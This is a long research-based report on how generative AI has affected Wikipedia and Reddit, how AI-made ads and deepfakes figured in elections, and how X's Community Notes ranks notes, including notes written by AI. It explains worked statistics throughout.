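In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that the Foundation had first reclassified traffic from bots designed to look human. The comparison has no control group, so it can't show how much of the fall AI caused.

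Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimate that Google's AI Overviews reduced visits from search engines to the English Wikipedia articles they studied by about 5%, or roughly 100 million visits a month. They compared about half a million English articles with the German and French versions, because Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but didn't begin doing so in the European Union until 2025. The effect on searches that showed an overview was probably larger, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure, according to Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

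It's harder to connect AI to the shortage of editors. New registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, a drop of 36%. Even if registrations fell in proportion to search visits, a 5% loss of visits would explain only a small part of the drop. Henner calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire", and thinks younger people's habit of scrolling instead of searching matters more.

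Editing on English Wikipedia peaked around 2007, long before ChatGPT, and the number of people who edit its articles each month has since fallen by about 69%, according to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* by Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026). Just after ChatGPT's release, edits to the pages where editors make policy dropped by 22% relative to article edits, but the researchers found no lasting change in the trend. Because they used article edits as the baseline, the study can't show whether AI reduced article writing. An earlier study by Lyu and others, described by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that recent, popular articles lost more readers if they resembled ChatGPT's answers than if they didn't. There was weaker evidence that they also lost edits.

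Wikipedia's leaders differ on how serious its loss of human traffic is. Co-founder Jimmy Wales considers it significant but not catastrophic, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить ШІ редагувати статті* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation (2026) describes the fall in page views and in visits from Google as part of a "structural shift".

### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

Wikipedia's editors have also had to deal with AI-generated text. A chatbot can produce an article in seconds, while a volunteer may need an hour to find out that its sources don't support it. In 2025, English Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete some AI-generated articles quickly, as reported in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. On 24 November that year, they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch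 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The current rule dates from 20 March 2026 and also covers existing articles. It prohibits editors from using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they check the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors discussed the rule and an overwhelming majority supported it. German Wikipedia had adopted a ban in February, with exceptions that include machine translation, and Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar rule in May.

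English Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content is difficult to enforce because some people naturally write like a chatbot. Under the rule, editors should not seek sanctions based on style alone and should check whether the text meets Wikipedia's content policies, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

AI text can also enter Wikipedia through the sources it cites. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that rely heavily on AI-generated text. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 Wikipedia references lead to 2,187 of these sites. An editor who follows every rule about writing may still cite an article that no person checked.

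### Reddit

Reddit, a network of forums moderated by volunteers, has held up much better. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 forums where people seek practical help, such as legal or technical advice, with 90 hobby forums, where members mostly share projects and photos. They counted posts from December 2021 to May 2022 and over the same months a year later, just after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice forums rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby forums. This rise could be due to chance, but the margin of error makes a fall of more than 3.4% unlikely.

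An earlier study by Gao and Hahn found a fall of about 8% in Reddit advice forums. It compared the forums with themselves a year earlier, so a decline already under way could look like an effect of ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki show how easily this happens by repeating their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Forums for idle curiosity, such as "Explain Like I'm Five", lost 18% of their posts relative to the hobby forums after the launch, but they had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years.

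Drift of this kind might account for some of the early estimates for Stack Overflow. It doesn't explain the later one well, because a decline of 18% a year comes to only 45% over three years, and Han and colleagues had already allowed for the earlier trend.

Six months may have been too short for people to change their habits. In 2024 and 2025, posting in the advice forums was 24% higher, relative to the hobby forums, than before ChatGPT. However, by then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and introduced AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit threads, so the rise is weak evidence of how chatbots affected posting.

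Totals could also have stayed steady despite a loss of human writers if AI posts had replaced theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki used a program that detects AI text to estimate that the share of AI-written posts had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums. A difference of about 5 points would be needed to hide a fall as large as the one Gao and Hahn reported. The estimates therefore suggest that AI posts aren't hiding such a fall, but they don't rule it out, because some of the margins of error extend past 5 points.

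Moderators began introducing rules on AI content soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). Some communities ban it entirely, while others, like Change My View, ban it only if the poster doesn't disclose it. To enforce these rules, moderators have to recognise AI content. On the forum r/RealOrAI, members judge together whether images and videos are genuine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) checked 285 of their verdicts and found that they had missed 24 of 119 AI-made posts and mistaken 55 of 166 real ones for AI. At that error rate, a moderator who deleted every post the group judged to be AI-made would remove a third of the genuine ones, though people probably choose unusually puzzling examples for a guessing forum.

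### How much new content does AI make?

Estimates of how much text is AI-generated vary widely from site to site. *Machines in the Crowd?* cites studies that put the share at about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles and roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora. These figures come from detection software, and some are old. They can't be averaged into a share for the whole Web, because researchers choose sites that interest them.

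Detectors make two kinds of mistake. They miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. If both error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them:

true AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI text. The table shows what three results would mean under two plausible false alarm rates.

| Share flagged | True share with 0.5% false alarms | True share with 1.5% false alarms |
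|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 49% |

A one-point difference in the false-alarm rate halves the smallest estimate and hardly affects the largest. The rate also depends on who is writing. In a test on 59,947 Reddit posts, *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that an older OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by Reddit users in general. Some of the flagged posts may have been AI-written.

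AI text is harder to detect when it is short or written by a newer model. Given two Reddit comments, one by a human and one by the recent model GLM-5.2, Ibrahim and Zaki's main detector would rank the AI comment as more machine-like only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They found no increase in AI comments in the advice forums, but with this detector they could easily have missed one.

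There is even less data on images and video. Hopke (2026), in *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, was surprised that the latest public estimate of AI image production dated from 2023, when people were making about 34 million a day. That figure counts images created, not images posted, so it can't show what share of posted images are AI-generated. Platforms' labels don't help much either, since they miss most AI-generated posts in some tests. Any single percentage for how much new online video is AI-generated would be largely a guess.

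### Are the losses worth worrying about?

The Stack Overflow figures support the most common reply, that chatbots have mainly replaced routine questions. Many of these already had good answers, and beginners are better off getting one in seconds without being criticized for posting a duplicate. Experts may also be glad to see fewer such questions.

But Han and colleagues note that beginners have traditionally started with easy questions, and someone who answers simple questions this year may answer hard ones in five years. A question put to a chatbot also leaves no public page for other people to find, correct or learn from, though the AI company may learn from the conversation.

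Another reply is that AI helps people contribute, for example by correcting the grammar of someone writing in a second language. Staff at Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, saw more and more AI-like text from these editors in early 2025. But they write in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that using AI wasn't necessarily a problem. Research cited by Reeves and colleagues suggests that language models make it easier to start editing but raise the standard that contributions have to meet.

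More text doesn't necessarily mean a healthier community, since people still have to maintain it. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), software generated over half the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese Wikipedias, and one user generated more than a million articles of disputed quality for the Egyptian Arabic edition.

Licensing could return some money to the sites. Wikipedia's text is free to reuse, but Wikimedia Enterprise charges companies for fast, reliable access to it, and Wales says several large technology companies have signed deals. In 2024, OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow and Google made one with Reddit. This money can pay for servers, staff and better editing tools, which matters when crawlers raise the cost of running a site, but it can't easily replace volunteers. On Stack Overflow and Reddit, the money goes to the company, and the people who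 wrote the posts generally get none of it.

### What would show lasting damage?

A site can lose visits and questions and still do its job, so a fall in either isn't enough to show harm. For Stack Overflow, the best test would be questions about software released since 2023. The loop would be doing real harm if programmers' hard questions about that software went unanswered in public more often than similar questions about older software once did, and chatbots also answered them badly. Researchers could also check whether fewer newcomers become regular answerers. So far, Han and colleagues have measured questions, but not the quality or speed of answers.

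AI's effect is easier to isolate on Wikipedia, because AI Overviews reached different countries at different times. Researchers could check whether the articles that lost the most search visits later gained fewer new editors, went out of date or kept errors longer than the same articles in other languages. A lasting gap would be strong evidence of damage. If the gap closed because existing editors took on more work, the articles would have recovered, but Wikipedia would depend on fewer people.

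## What has AI done in elections so far?

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. Nearly three billion people were due to vote in that period, and the Forum warned that AI would make false information easier to produce. In *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, Tucker (2023) had told American campaigns to watch for opportunities as well as risks.

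Some of what people feared happened. That same month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in the primary. But researchers who reviewed the year found less deception than they had expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have produced most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Loreben Tuquero, who covers AI for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, told the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2026) that most misinformation in 2024 consisted of written claims, because AI-generated content generally didn't look real enough.

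Much of the AI content was ordinary campaigning in an unusual form. In Indonesia, according to NPR (2024), the Golkar party posted an AI-generated video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsed its candidates. Golkar supported Suharto's former son-in-law, who won the presidency soon afterwards, though that doesn't show the video helped him.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election, largely, it said, because there was too little data on how such content affects voters. The reviews of 2024 are therefore good evidence that convincing fakes were not widespread, but much weaker evidence that the fakes people saw had no effect.

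### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI far more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, identified 220 midterm ads that sponsors had made at least partly with AI. Sponsors had spent more than $137 million on these ads by 11 October 2026, compared with less than $50,000 on such ads in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Deck (2026) gave a higher total after the election in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

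These sums are mostly the cost of showing the advertisements on television and online, so they don't measure how much campaigns spent on AI. An advertisement can also be counted when its only AI-generated content is a shot of two people shaking hands.

For *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project staff followed news reports, searched for advertisements with an AI disclaimer and looked for AI visuals themselves. These methods miss advertisements in which the AI isn't noticeable, so the true total is probably higher. The group began publishing this count only in May 2026, so closer attention may explain a little of the increase since 2024, but it could hardly explain a factor of more than 2,700.

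AI advertisements were a small part of the campaign, at least early on. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reported at least $19.7 million in spending on them by late May, about 1% of all advertising spending to that point in races for Congress and governor.

Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81% of the 220 advertisements and 88% of the spending. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) had correctly forecast that one side would do most of the AI campaigning. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that Republican leaders' support for AI made their voters more likely to accept such advertisements. In a survey described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20% of Republican consultants and 11% of Democratic consultants thought it ethical to make an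 entire advertisement with AI without telling the public.

The content ranged from obvious mockery to invented statements. In Ohio, a Republican group showed an AI-generated Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate, as a birthday guest who wouldn't go home (Shuham, 2026, *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?*). In Texas, an advertisement for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, showed his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech about God and gender that he never gave. This was a deepfake, a recording made or altered with AI to show someone doing or saying something they didn't.

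Some advertisements are harder to classify. One showed an AI-generated Talarico reading posts attributed to the real one, with a small disclosure in the corner. Hany Farid, the digital forensics expert who examined the fake abuse video about Talarico, told the television station KEYT that he hadn't noticed the disclosure at first. He also thought that even if the posts were real, watching the candidate read them "lands differently", and that the advertisement could reasonably count as deceptive.

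By early September, the project had counted 164 advertisements, on which sponsors had spent just under $80 million. Of these, 69% had no AI disclaimer, and they received 78% of the spending. Sponsors spent about 1.6 times as much on the average advertisement without a disclaimer as on the average one with a disclaimer. The real share without disclaimers is probably higher than 69%, because disclaimers help the project find advertisements.

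No federal law requires a disclaimer on AI-generated media in political ads, but by June 2026 more than 30 states had passed some kind of law on such media, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley.

Outsiders can count AI advertisements, but they can't easily study the other ways campaigns use AI. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican strategists used AI to simulate how voters would react to events such as the war with Iran, and to scan social media for changes in public opinion. These uses may matter more than a cartoonish video. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) notes that the 2016 Trump campaign appeared to be neglecting digital advertising, and that the public learned only later how heavily the campaign had relied on it.

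### Did the advertisements change votes?

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), published by NPR after the election, describes heavy Republican losses even though the Republican side had bought most of the AI advertisements. Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements and had much left to try.

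The results show that AI advertising doesn't guarantee victory, but it may still have changed some votes. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Republicans might have lost by a larger or smaller margin without the advertisements. The strategists' comments aren't strong evidence either, because people who have just lost may prefer to blame inexperience with a new tool.

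Before the vote, some strategists and political experts said the advertisements seemed effective, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. However, *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made advertisements. But voters can dislike an attack advertisement and still think less of its target.

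Whether an advertisement works is a separate question from whether AI makes it work better than an ordinary attack that costs the same to broadcast. Researchers can't answer either question from election results, because there was no control group. Campaigns also spend most where they expect a close race, so places with many AI advertisements differ from places with few in ways that affect the vote.

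A randomised experiment would avoid this problem, but the effects of political advertising are usually small. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments, with about 34,000 participants, on advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement changed people's opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

Small effects require very large experiments. Suppose researchers show an AI advertisement to one group and nothing to another, then ask everyone how they will vote. If voters are about evenly split, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

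n = 3.92 / d²

where d is the difference in vote share that the researchers want to detect. The constant 3.92 gives them an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual standard of statistical significance.

| Real effect on vote share | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 3,100 |
| 2 percentage points | about 20,000 |
| 1 percentage point | about 78,000 |
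| 0.5 percentage points | about 310,000 |

Researchers need fewer participants if they ask about voting intentions beforehand and adjust for the answers. Even so, an effect large enough to decide a close Senate race could be too small for a typical experiment to detect. An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, which is too large to detect such an effect.

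The effect is even harder to see when the opposing campaign responds. Talarico answered with an advertisement in which he walked past television sets showing the AI attacks and said he didn't need AI, "because the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another of his advertisements carried the label "Made by humans, not AI", as Shuham (2026) reports in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. If Talarico lost one point from the attack and regained 0.8 from the reply, the result would show a loss of only 0.2 points, even though both advertisements had changed votes. Without the reply, he would have lost the full point.

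### A false withdrawal in Ireland

Ireland's presidential election of October 2025 shows how a fake video can matter even if it doesn't change the result. A few days before the vote, a video on Facebook imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the public broadcaster. AI versions of RTÉ journalists reported that Catherine Connolly, the favourite, had withdrawn, and an AI version of Connolly confirmed it. Meta removed the video after complaints.

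The story was more believable than it sounds, because another candidate, Jim Gavin, really had withdrawn earlier that month. The video could also have reduced Connolly's vote without making her supporters like her less, since anyone who believed it might have stayed at home.

Connolly won about 63% of the vote and led by more than 400,000 votes, so the video can't plausibly have affected who won. Nobody knows whether it kept some people from voting. In a contest decided by a few hundred votes, the same video could have given the losing side good reason to suspect it had been cheated, with no way to find out.

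### Costs for candidates and election officials

False claims can harm candidates even if they don't change the vote. Ridout expects candidates to spend more time answering such claims and less time explaining what they would do in office. Talarico's replies suggest that this had begun, though a candidate may gain from looking like the victim of a dirty campaign.

The harm is more personal when people use AI to depict a candidate in humiliating or sexual material. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, searched deepfake websites and found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual images depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. Such images can hurt the person depicted and make others hesitate to run for office, even if nobody believes they are real.

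Voters have less protection against AI fakes in small local races, because they know little about the candidates and few reporters cover the races. In a 2025 school board race near Columbus, Ohio, three male candidates released AI-generated clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things. The men lost, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, and people disagreed about whether the clips were dangerous or lighthearted fun.

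Election officials have to respond to false claims about when, where and how people can vote, whoever made them. Bode and Groome describe survey research by Lia Merivaki of Washington State University that found officials worried most about the accuracy of AI-generated election content and its effect on public trust. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the same meeting that AI companies and officials communicate poorly, and that many officials lack the time and skills to use AI tools that might help them. This is decent evidence of officials' worries, but it doesn't measure how many hours they spent on AI-generated rumours in 2026, or whether they would otherwise have spent those hours on older kinds of rumour.

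### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people deny the truth. Once people know that AI can fabricate a recording, someone caught on a genuine one can call it fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally in Detroit. Other photographs and videos showed the same crowd of thousands.

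In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno report five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested whether such denials work. They showed participants reports of real scandals involving politicians and randomly varied how the politician responded. Falsely calling the story misinformation won the politician more support than staying silent or apologising. This worked whether the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or accused opponents of a smear.

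The denials worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. The video result may be less reassuring now, because the experiments took place when most people had never seen a convincing AI video, before campaigns began filling voters' feeds with AI-generated versions of their opponents. Repeating the video experiment today would be one of the more useful studies on this subject. The denials also didn't reduce people's general trust in the media, but each participant saw only one or two scandals, and the concern is that trust would fall after hundreds.

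In an older British experiment, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. People who saw a deceptive version were more likely to be unsure what to believe than to be fooled, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The evidence that uncertainty lowered trust is weaker than the evidence that the videos caused uncertainty, because the researchers could randomly assign only the videos.

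Ridout describes the same temptation for voters, who may say "I don't know what to believe anymore" and stop believing anything. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports similar fears among other experts. A campaign that uses deepfakes may also damage its own side's credibility. FiftyPlusOne argues that voters who learn to distrust deepfake advertisements may not be convinced by a later, more credible advertisement making the same claim.

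### What surveys of trust can show

People say they are worried about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from September 2025, more than half of Americans weren't confident they could detect AI-generated content. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that only 1% of respondents to a survey by a political consultants' foundation named AI as their most credible source of election information. One in five voters nevertheless planned to use AI to look into a race.

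These answers show how people feel about AI, but they don't show that AI has reduced trust in anything else. To test that, researchers need to ask the same question over many years. Pew found that 76% of Americans had at least some trust in information from national news organisations in 2016, and 56% in October 2025. Trust in information from social media barely changed over the same period and stood at 37% in 2025. If AI fakes were the main cause, trust would probably have fallen most for social media, where people are most likely to come across them.

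Much of the long decline in Americans' trust in the news came before generative AI. Gallup has asked Americans about their trust in newspapers, television and radio since the 1970s, when about 70% had at least a fair amount. By 2016 this had fallen to 32%, and in 2025 it was 28%. In the dozens of countries the Reuters Institute surveys, trust in news stayed at about 40% from 2023 to 2025, while AI images and chatbots became common.

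None of this shows that AI is harmless to trust. A survey has no comparison group that lived through the same years without AI, and a steady average can hide the fact that some people now trust too much and others too little. Less trust also isn't always bad. Someone who used to believe every video and now looks for a second source has become a better judge of evidence, but may give the same survey answers as someone who has given up on working out what's true.

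### Was the alarm overdone?

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay think much of the alarm about AI in elections was exaggerated. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they argue that changing many people's votes is difficult with any technology, that voters pay limited attention to politics, and that there was already more misinformation than most people would ever look at. On this view, cheaper fakes add little. The evidence on votes so far mostly supports them, as does the limited reach of most foreign operations that investigators have exposed.

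But their argument applies best to fakes from unknown accounts that struggle to find an audience. In 2026 the sponsors were often candidates and well-funded political groups that could pay to reach viewers on television, so they hardly faced the distribution problem that held back many covert operations.

Some people worry more about gradual harm than about any single election. Merivaki calls the threat to election administration systemic, and PolitiFact quotes researchers who think Trump's regular use of AI imagery has made it normal for other politicians. Campaigns are also still learning, and Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. The persuasion trials suggest that such targeting may add less than people fear, but they tested conversations, not video.

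The case for slow harm is strongest for people humiliated by deepfakes, because the fakes harm them whether or not any votes change. It is weakest for public trust as a whole, which was already declining, because a decline caused by AI would look much the same. To separate AI's effect from the existing decline, researchers could follow the same voters through several elections, record how many AI fakes each of them sees, and regularly test whether they can still recognise and accept genuine evidence.

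## Can AI help large groups correct errors and find agreement?

Ranked feeds and simple votes don't work well for correcting errors on subjects that divide people, because feeds favour posts that get reactions and votes favour the larger side. Some systems instead look for content that gets good ratings from people who usually disagree with each other, which researchers call bridging-based ranking. The best-studied example is X's Community Notes.

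### How Community Notes chooses a note

Twitter began the scheme in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. A volunteer writes a short note, usually with a source, and other volunteers rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula that the software uses to predict each rating:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

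The software uses only the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics. It finds the values that bring its predictions closest to those ratings, so volunteers who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint values. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain that negative viewpoint values closely match left-leaning raters and positive ones right-leaning raters. The last term raises the predicted rating when a rater and a note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

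The note's score is its helpfulness term alone, which is the approval left over after the model accounts for the other terms. The mean and the leniency describe the raters, and the last term describes how well the note suits one side.

Suppose two volunteers write notes under the post about the town's tap water. One note accuses the council's critics of lying, and the other links to last week's test results. The overall mean is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and the council's critics have a viewpoint of −1 and its supporters +1.

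| Note | Critics' rating | Supporters' rating | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Test results | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the accusation, the formula gives supporters 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 and critics 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0. Viewpoint completely explains the ratings, so the note's helpfulness is zero. For the test results, both sides get 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1. The note's helpfulness is 0.5 because viewpoint doesn't affect the ratings. A note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to appear, so only the second note can.

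Recruiting more council supporters as raters wouldn't help the accusation. If 90 of 100 raters supported the council, 90% would call the accusation helpful, which would have been enough under an earlier rule that required 84%, but its helpfulness under the formula would still be about zero.

The software also holds scores down until a note has enough ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this has about the same effect as adding nine neutral ratings to every note. With n real ratings, the note about the test results would score 0.5 × n/(n + 9). It would score 0.26 with ten ratings and would need 36 to reach 0.40. The number of ratings needed varies with the overall mean and the raters, and on X the practical minimum is about ten. Holding scores down protects against a few friends pushing a note through, but it also delays good notes.

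X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can reproduce its decisions, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out.

### What notes do to sharing

Twitter randomly showed the notes to some users and hid them from others. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at the company, found that people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. In a survey experiment, notes chosen by the formula made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. A later survey put the formula's effect at 26%, so its advantage may be smaller than it first seemed.

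These experiments measured individual decisions. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) measured how far posts spread, comparing posts that received a visible note with similar posts that didn't. Reposts fell by 61.2% after a note appeared, but total reposts, including those made before the note, fell by only 14.9%. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) used another method on posts from 2023 and found that reposts fell by 46.1% after a note appeared and by 11.6% in total.

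The two figures differ so much because notes arrive late. In Chuai's data, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, whereas posts took an average of only 6.25 hours to collect half of their first 36 hours' reposts. Slaughter and colleagues show how quickly a note loses its value:

| Time from post to note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
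| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after its post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3%. The estimate comes from a simulation, but it suggests that publishing notes faster matters more than making them more convincing.

Besides affecting sharing, notes raised by 94.3% the odds that authors would delete their posts. Research covered in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) found 13.2% more anger in replies after a note appeared. People may be angry with the person who misled them, so this might not be a bad sign.

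### The notes nobody sees

X displays only about 9% of proposed notes, according to Laprevotte. Meta, which replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with a similar scheme in 2025, displays 6%. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappear because new ratings change their score.

Many of the other notes are bad or unnecessary. But Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every test except the helpfulness score and found that about a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% got no more ratings from established volunteers after the first day.

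Laprevotte proposes displaying a note when the evidence for it is stronger, on all eight measures, than the evidence for several notes that X has already displayed. The measures include how much support and opposition the note has on each side. Tested on past data, this rule would have displayed almost 36,000 extra notes, which raters drawn from across the volunteer population judged about as helpful as the notes that only X displayed. But notes that both systems displayed would have appeared a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. A better rule for choosing notes can increase the number displayed, but it can do little to shorten the time people take to write and rate them.

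### AI as a note writer

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while only people rated them. X adopted this approach, and the first AI writer started in September. Outside developers can also run AI writers, which receive posts that users have questioned, for example by requesting a note or asking Grok whether the post is true. Raters see the resulting notes with an AI label. An AI writer must first pass automatic quality checks. It can then submit up to 50 notes a day if its net success rate is 10%, and up to 500 if it is 20%.

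X itself runs the largest AI writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One model picks posts where a note is likely to succeed. Two versions of Grok then search the Web and X and draft notes, and further models reject drafts that seem weak, including those whose sources don't match the picture in the post. After submission, another program monitors the ratings and deletes poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings.

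Since AI writers started contributing to Community Notes, the number of helpful notes per day has risen by 86%. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 52% of helpful notes but received only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people, so AI and human writers partly cover different posts. Miller and colleagues are evaluating a system they built, but outside researchers have also found that AI notes do well. The think tank R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that between September 2025 and March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes were displayed, compared with 8.9% of human notes.

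That comparison somewhat favours AI, because AI writers work only on posts that users have already questioned. Li and Bakker made a fairer comparison by running their own AI writer for three months and comparing its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes, but the human notes had usually come first and collected more ratings. Among raters who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had an average helpfulness of 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all tended to prefer the AI notes, though the preference was weakest on the right. On posts about AI-generated content, the AI notes had little or no advantage.

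AI has done much less to increase the supply of raters. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submitted notes rose 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03). The same volunteers have more notes to rate, which is why X's writer deletes its weaker ones.

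Note writing has also become concentrated among a few contributors. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. If several of them use similar models and sources, they may all make the same mistake or overlook the same subjects. Human raters can reject bad notes, but their ratings can't make up for missing ones.

AI may also draw people away from the scheme. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes research that found note submissions fell substantially around the time Grok began answering questions on X in March 2025. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that some people asked Grok instead of writing a note.

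### Organised raters and unpopular truths

A group can suppress a note more easily than it can publish a bad one. Suppose 100 people, half from each side, rate the note about the test results, and all find it helpful. Its score is 0.5 × 100/109, or about 0.46. If m of them rate it as unhelpful instead, the average rating falls by m/100 and the score becomes (0.5 − m/100) × 100/109. With six unhelpful ratings the score is 0.404, and with seven it is 0.394, so seven people out of 100 can keep the note off the site.

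The example leaves out X's defences. The original system, for instance, first gave notes a provisional verdict, then calculated the final scores without raters whose early ratings had matched these verdicts less than 66% of the time. Even so, Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes, and research showing that accounts can also manipulate the algorithm by pretending to agree across party lines. Someone with many AI-run accounts could do this by having them rate uncontroversial notes honestly for months before using them on a note that mattered.

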